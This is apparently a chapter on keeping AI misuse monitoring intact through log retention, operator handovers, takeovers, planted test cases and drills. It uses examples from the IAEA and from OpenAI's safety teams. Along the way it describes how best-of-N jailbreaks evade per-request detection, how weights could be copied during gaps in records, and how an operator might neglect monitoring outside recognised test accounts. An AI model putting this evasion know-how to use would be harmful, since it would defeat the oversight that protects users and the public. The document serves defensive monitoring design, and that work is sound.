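Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each has a 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 400 will succeed about 87% of the time, even if no single request looks alarming. An attacker who spreads them evenly over 40 days leaves 300 in a 30-day log but only ten in a one-day log. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a subtler example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

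Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026 for this reason, though it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It made a concession less than three months after launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but that headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30 days was still the default in November, and that eligible businesses could use some of the models without retention for a limited time, under an arrangement that Anthropic "may modify or withdraw". Real-time classifiers still applied to their traffic.

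Automated analysis of encrypted records reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. In an appeal, somebody has to read the conversation to decide whether the detector was wrong. After an incident, investigators may need details that nobody thought to preserve.

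Keeping text for 30 days and hashes, scores and settings for a year is a reasonable compromise for the invented company. An attacker who sends ten variations a month would probably escape notice, and a new owner who gained control of both groups of key holders could still read 300 million calls. If the company expected a hostile takeover, it should keep the text for a shorter time, even though it would then miss more attacks.

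## Handing the system over and testing that it still works

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on particular people holding keys, accounts and duties. When those people change, the company has to hand everything over without a gap, and outsiders need a way to check that the oversight still works. That check requires evidence from before the change, so the company has to start collecting it while the old operator is still in charge.

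### The handover, step by step

Suppose a new team takes over the invented company's monitor, review queue and log, and the old team is willing to help. The handover has seven steps:

1. The two teams list every power over the oversight infrastructure and who holds it.
2. They freeze the settings for two days and sign a baseline, which records how the oversight is set up and how well it works.
3. Both teams run the oversight in parallel for two weeks, while the old team still makes the decisions.
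4. The company replaces the old team's keys with new ones.
5. It revokes the old team's access.
6. An outside witness signs the final state of the old team's log.
7. Someone outside both teams repeats the tests in the baseline.

The teams should compile the list from both the organisation chart and the systems themselves. The chart might show eight engineers who can edit the routing, while the software has eleven accounts with that power, including two that belong to people who have left and one used by an automated program. Some important powers are easy to overlook, such as resetting a key holder's password, setting the reviewers' budget or cancelling the witness's contract. If nobody holds a power that the oversight needs, the company should appoint someone before going further.

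The baseline would include the monitor's hash, the threshold of 0.8, the exempt accounts and when each exemption ends, the volume of 120 alerts a day, the six reviewers and their 24 minutes per alert, and the results of recent tests. Both teams would sign it so that neither could later blame the other for a fault, and the outside evaluators would keep a copy.

The parallel run is the most time-consuming part of the handover. In two weeks the monitor raises 1,680 alerts, and reviewing each one a second time would take 672 hours, the full working time of six more reviewers. If the new team repeats only a random fifth, it needs about 134 hours. The disagreements between the teams are the most useful result, because they expose rules that the old team followed but never wrote down. Repeating reviews also means that more people read customers' conversations, which is another reason to repeat only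 a sample.

The old team shouldn't just pass on its keys, since anyone who hands over a key can keep a copy. If three former holders of shares in a quorum key kept their old shares, they could still rebuild the old key, so the company has to create a new key and encrypt the data again. Old backups remain readable with the old key until someone deletes or re-encrypts them. Where the software counts each holder's approval separately, the company can replace one holder at a time and check that each new signature works, so a mistake doesn't lock everyone out.

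Revocation normally comes after the new keys work, for the same reason. It has to cover open sessions, automated programs and emergency access as well as people's accounts, and someone should then try each old login to confirm that it fails. The witness signs after that, because any entries the old team wrote after an earlier signature would look like the new team's work. The new team then copies the signed root into its first log entry, which links the records from the two periods.

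### Three safety teams at OpenAI

Outsiders rarely see any of these steps when an AI company reorganises. OpenAI has moved the work of three safety teams since 2024, and each time it briefly explained where the work went.

OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, was less than a year old when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it separate. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company hadn't put enough computing resources into the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", and its president,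 Greg Brockman, said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

Many of the people left too. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight others who had gone, including the cofounder John Schulman. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August. These departures make "integration" hard to assess from outside, because people who have resigned can't pass on their knowledge to colleagues.

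The October article was about the end of a second team, AGI readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that the staff would be "distributed among other teams". The economic researchers would report to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage didn't say where the others would go.

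OpenAI disputes a report that it broke up the third team, its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget corrected its own story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article.

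In both accounts, separate people were responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still formed a team. Brockman said the wider restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech.

People who work beside the engineers learn about problems sooner, and TNW points out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But a separate team has its own budget and somebody to argue for it when the company makes decisions. TNW also worries that no single group now sees all the risks together, and that the people who judge a model's dangers work in the teams that want to release it. OpenAI did slow its next model in early August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so someone there still had the authority to do that.

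Outsiders would learn more from a published list of powers than from the name of a team. For preparedness, the list would show who decides that a model has reached a dangerous level, who can delay a release, who can overrule that person, and how much computing the testers can use without asking permission. If OpenAI had published such a list in June and again in August, readers could have compared the two and largely ignored the argument about the word "disbanded".

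### Continuity of knowledge

A baseline is useful only while people can trace what has happened since. Nuclear inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can't keep an inspector in every storeroom, so its inspectors count or measure the material, then use seals and cameras to monitor it until they return.

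The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) describes a seal as a device that shows tampering, because it breaks or records the opening if someone opens the container. Inspectors have to examine the seal, its attachment and the container, since an intruder might cut through the back of the box. Cameras record movements in and around the store. If the seal and the recordings are in order, inspectors can rely on their earlier count. If a seal is broken, they measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

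#### The cameras in Iran

In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted extra monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out the monitoring measures, but it let the cameras keep running, with the recordings kept in Iran under IAEA seal. The inspectors couldn't watch the recordings. They hoped to use them later to reconstruct what they had missed, if Iran returned to the agreement.

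On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to take away the equipment it had installed under the agreement. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, a device that monitored uranium enrichment at Natanz and another that measured the output of a heavy water plant. They stored everything under seal. "Forty-something" other cameras stayed in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

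The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), dated 9 June, said that if the recordings stayed under seal and the cameras were back within three to four weeks, the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against them. After that, it would need much stricter measures. The record was already incomplete, because an incident at a workshop in Karaj in June 2021 had destroyed some recordings, and inspectors couldn't replace the cameras there until December.

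By September, more than 12 weeks had passed. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, count the installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and measure the enriched uranium that had left them. But they couldn't tell how many centrifuges Iran had built and stored elsewhere, or how much heavy water it had made. According to the IAEA's September report of the same title (2022), reconciling Iran's declared stocks with those of February 2021 would be very difficult even if Iran handed over all its records and the sealed recordings proved complete.

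Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, had warned in June that "no one can go into an agreement without knowing what your baseline is", in a statement quoted by Crisis Group. Three years later, in September 2025, an IAEA report quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) said the agency would not be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate.

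After the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran also kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium. In November 2026 they still couldn't verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that the agency couldn't rule out that some had been diverted, though this isn't evidence that Iran did so. Inspectors who returned would have to find and measure the material again.

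#### What a gap would cost the invented company

If the monitor is down for a day during the handover but the company keeps logging calls, the new team can score that day's calls later, until the company deletes their text after 30 days.

Copies of the model's weights are more like the centrifuges. At the speed assumed earlier, someone could copy the weights out in about 13 minutes, so an hour without a record of network traffic leaves time for four copies. Checking the hash afterwards would show that nobody had altered the original, but no inspection of the company's servers could rule out a copy elsewhere. The company should therefore keep recording access to the weights throughout the handover, if necessary by having an outside firm run a second recorder while the first changes hands.

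It should also decide in advance how long each record can be interrupted before the baseline expires, as the IAEA did with its limit of three to four weeks. The limit might be several days for the text of calls and a few minutes for access to the weights.

### A departure, a reorganisation, a sale and a forced takeover

When one person leaves on good terms, the company can do all seven steps on a small scale during the notice period. The most useful question to ask them is which settings they meant to be temporary. If the company dismisses someone it suspects of sabotage, it should revoke their access before telling them, even though this rules out a parallel run.

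People tend to forget to revoke access in a reorganisation, because everyone still works at the company and keeps their logins. An engineer who moves from routing to billing may end up with access to both, which would undo the separation of duties. A reorganisation also has no obvious date for starting a handover, so the company could start one whenever anyone on the list of powers changes job or gets a new boss.

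In a sale, the seller wants the oversight to look good until it has been paid, while the buyer has a reason to look for faults before the sale and may want to cut costs after it. They could agree to hold back part of the price until the oversight passes the final tests, though the buyer must not be able to keep the money by breaking the monitor. The buyer usually can't take control before the sale closes, so during the parallel run its staff should only observe and make practice decisions. The buyer's lawyers also have to establish which legal duties it inherits. If it buys only the weights and servers, the people who know how the monitor works may stay with the seller.

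In a forced takeover, the old operator may have no time to act and the new one may not want a baseline, so the company has to prepare beforehand. Suppose it signs a baseline every month and leaves it with the outside evaluators. At thirty changes a week, up to about 130 changes could separate the last baseline from the takeover. But if a witness has signed each change before it took effect, the evaluators can start from that baseline and work out exactly what the settings were on the last day before the takeover.

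A forced takeover also changes the order of the steps. The witness should sign the latest log state as soon as it hears of the takeover, and the body that runs the keyserver should stop releasing keys until it knows who is in charge. That may interrupt the service for customers and could deny keys to a legitimate new owner, so the agreement with both bodies has to define what counts as a forced takeover. The evaluators can also test the monitor through ordinary customer accounts, without the new operator's help.

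### Comparing the monitor before and after

Suppose the monitor raised 840 flags in the week before the handover and 665 in the week after. If flags arrive independently, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The standard error of the difference is then √(840 + 665), or 38.8. The drop of 175 is about 4.5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

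The calculation shows that something changed, but the monitor may be fine. If traffic fell from 70 million calls a week to 55.4 million, the same monitor would raise about 665 flags. Dividing flags by calls corrects for changes in traffic, but the rate could still fall for other reasons. For example, a security firm whose legitimate tests used to cause 25 flags a day might have left during the sale.

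Flags may also arrive in bursts, because one persistent user can trigger several. If they come in groups of four, the standard error doubles and the same fall is only about 2.3 standard errors. The company should check how much the count normally varies from week to week before relying on the Poisson figure.

Planted test cases avoid most of these problems. An outside evaluator writes requests that the monitor ought to catch, sends them through ordinary-looking accounts and counts how many it flags. Suppose it flagged 190 of 200 before the handover and 160 of 200 afterwards. Each case is either caught or missed, so the variance of the count is np(1 − p), where n is the number of cases and p the share caught. That gives:

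- before: 200 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5
- after: 200 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32

The standard error of the difference is √(9.5 + 32), or 6.4, so the fall of 30 is about 4.7 standard errors. Changes in customer traffic can't explain the fall, because the evaluator chose which cases to send. The share of cases missed has risen from 5% to 20%, so if real misuse resembles the test cases, four times as much of it now gets through.

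The two sets of cases must be equally difficult. The evaluator can write 400 cases and divide them at random, using half before the handover and half after. Sending the same 200 twice would make the comparison more precise, but someone might have recognised them the first time and adjusted the monitor to catch them.

The tests also help to interpret the weekly count. If false alarms fell in the same proportion as correct flags, the loss of sensitivity would reduce the count from 840 to about 707. The remaining difference of 42 is small enough to be chance. To look for the cause of the lost sensitivity, the evaluator compares the monitor's hash and threshold with the baseline. If they match, some calls may no longer reach the monitor, or a new version of the company's model may write in a way that the monitor handles badly.

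Small losses are harder to detect. A fall from 190 to 184 would be only 1.2 standard errors, and the evaluator would need about 540 cases in each set for the same proportional fall to reach two standard errors.

The evaluator should spread the 190 planted cases over four weeks, which adds about seven alerts a day to the usual 120. Reviewers are unlikely to notice that increase, whereas adding all the cases in one day would reveal the test. The company must remove the planted cases from the weekly count so that they don't distort it. The evaluator should also regularly change the accounts used for the test, because a new operator who identified them could monitor those accounts properly and neglect the rest.

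It also helps to follow each case to a reviewer's decision, because testing the software alone won't show whether the reviewers can keep up. If the new owner has cut the six reviewers to two and each alert still takes 24 minutes to review, the monitor may flag 190 cases as before while the reviewers reach only about 63 of them.

### Drills

Planted cases test only the response to a customer's misuse. The company can use drills to test what happens if a manager tells an engineer to switch off monitoring without the required approval. These drills affect only test accounts, so no real call goes unmonitored. The company should give each drill one purpose and define the expected result in advance.

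| Purpose | Who gives the order | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ask for the missing approval | The engineer's own manager | The engineer refuses or asks for approval before acting |
| Others notice when staff obey | A manager, to an engineer who has agreed to comply | Someone outside the manager's team reports it within four hours |
| The leadership can't keep it quiet | The chief executive | An outside body hears about it within a day |
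| The company can recover | Any manager | Monitoring is back within an hour, and someone has scored the missed test calls |

The drills in the first two rows have to be separate. If an engineer refuses the order, which is a good result, monitoring stays on and the drill doesn't test whether anyone else would notice it being turned off.

If the company runs 60 drills of the second kind and people notice all of them, the true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. The chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.9%. With one miss in 60, the bound would be about 7.7%. The company would need 299 drills without a miss to lower the bound to 1%.

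The bound applies only to drills of that kind. A company that tests only during a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours when monitoring could stop. Staff who report a middle manager might not report the chief executive, who can dismiss them. And if the same engineer noticed all 60 drills, the company doesn't know whether anyone else would notice while she is on holiday. The company should vary the time, the manager and the people on duty, and record who raised the alarm.

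The count of successful drills also has to start again when the operator changes. Sixty successes under the old owner are weak evidence about a team that has new managers and may have lost half its members. If the team ran ten drills in the first month after a sale and passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%. That is a poor guarantee, but ten drills are enough to reveal a team that notices almost nothing.

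A manager caught switching off the monitor could claim that it was only a drill. To prevent this, the evaluator writes down the plan for each drill and gives the witness a hash of it beforehand, so that an order without a matching plan cannot be passed off as a drill. Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and should respond to every order in the same way. They also need a promise that nobody will be punished for refusing an order that turns out to be genuine or for reporting one that turns out to be a drill, and they will judge that promise by what happens to the first person who relies on it.
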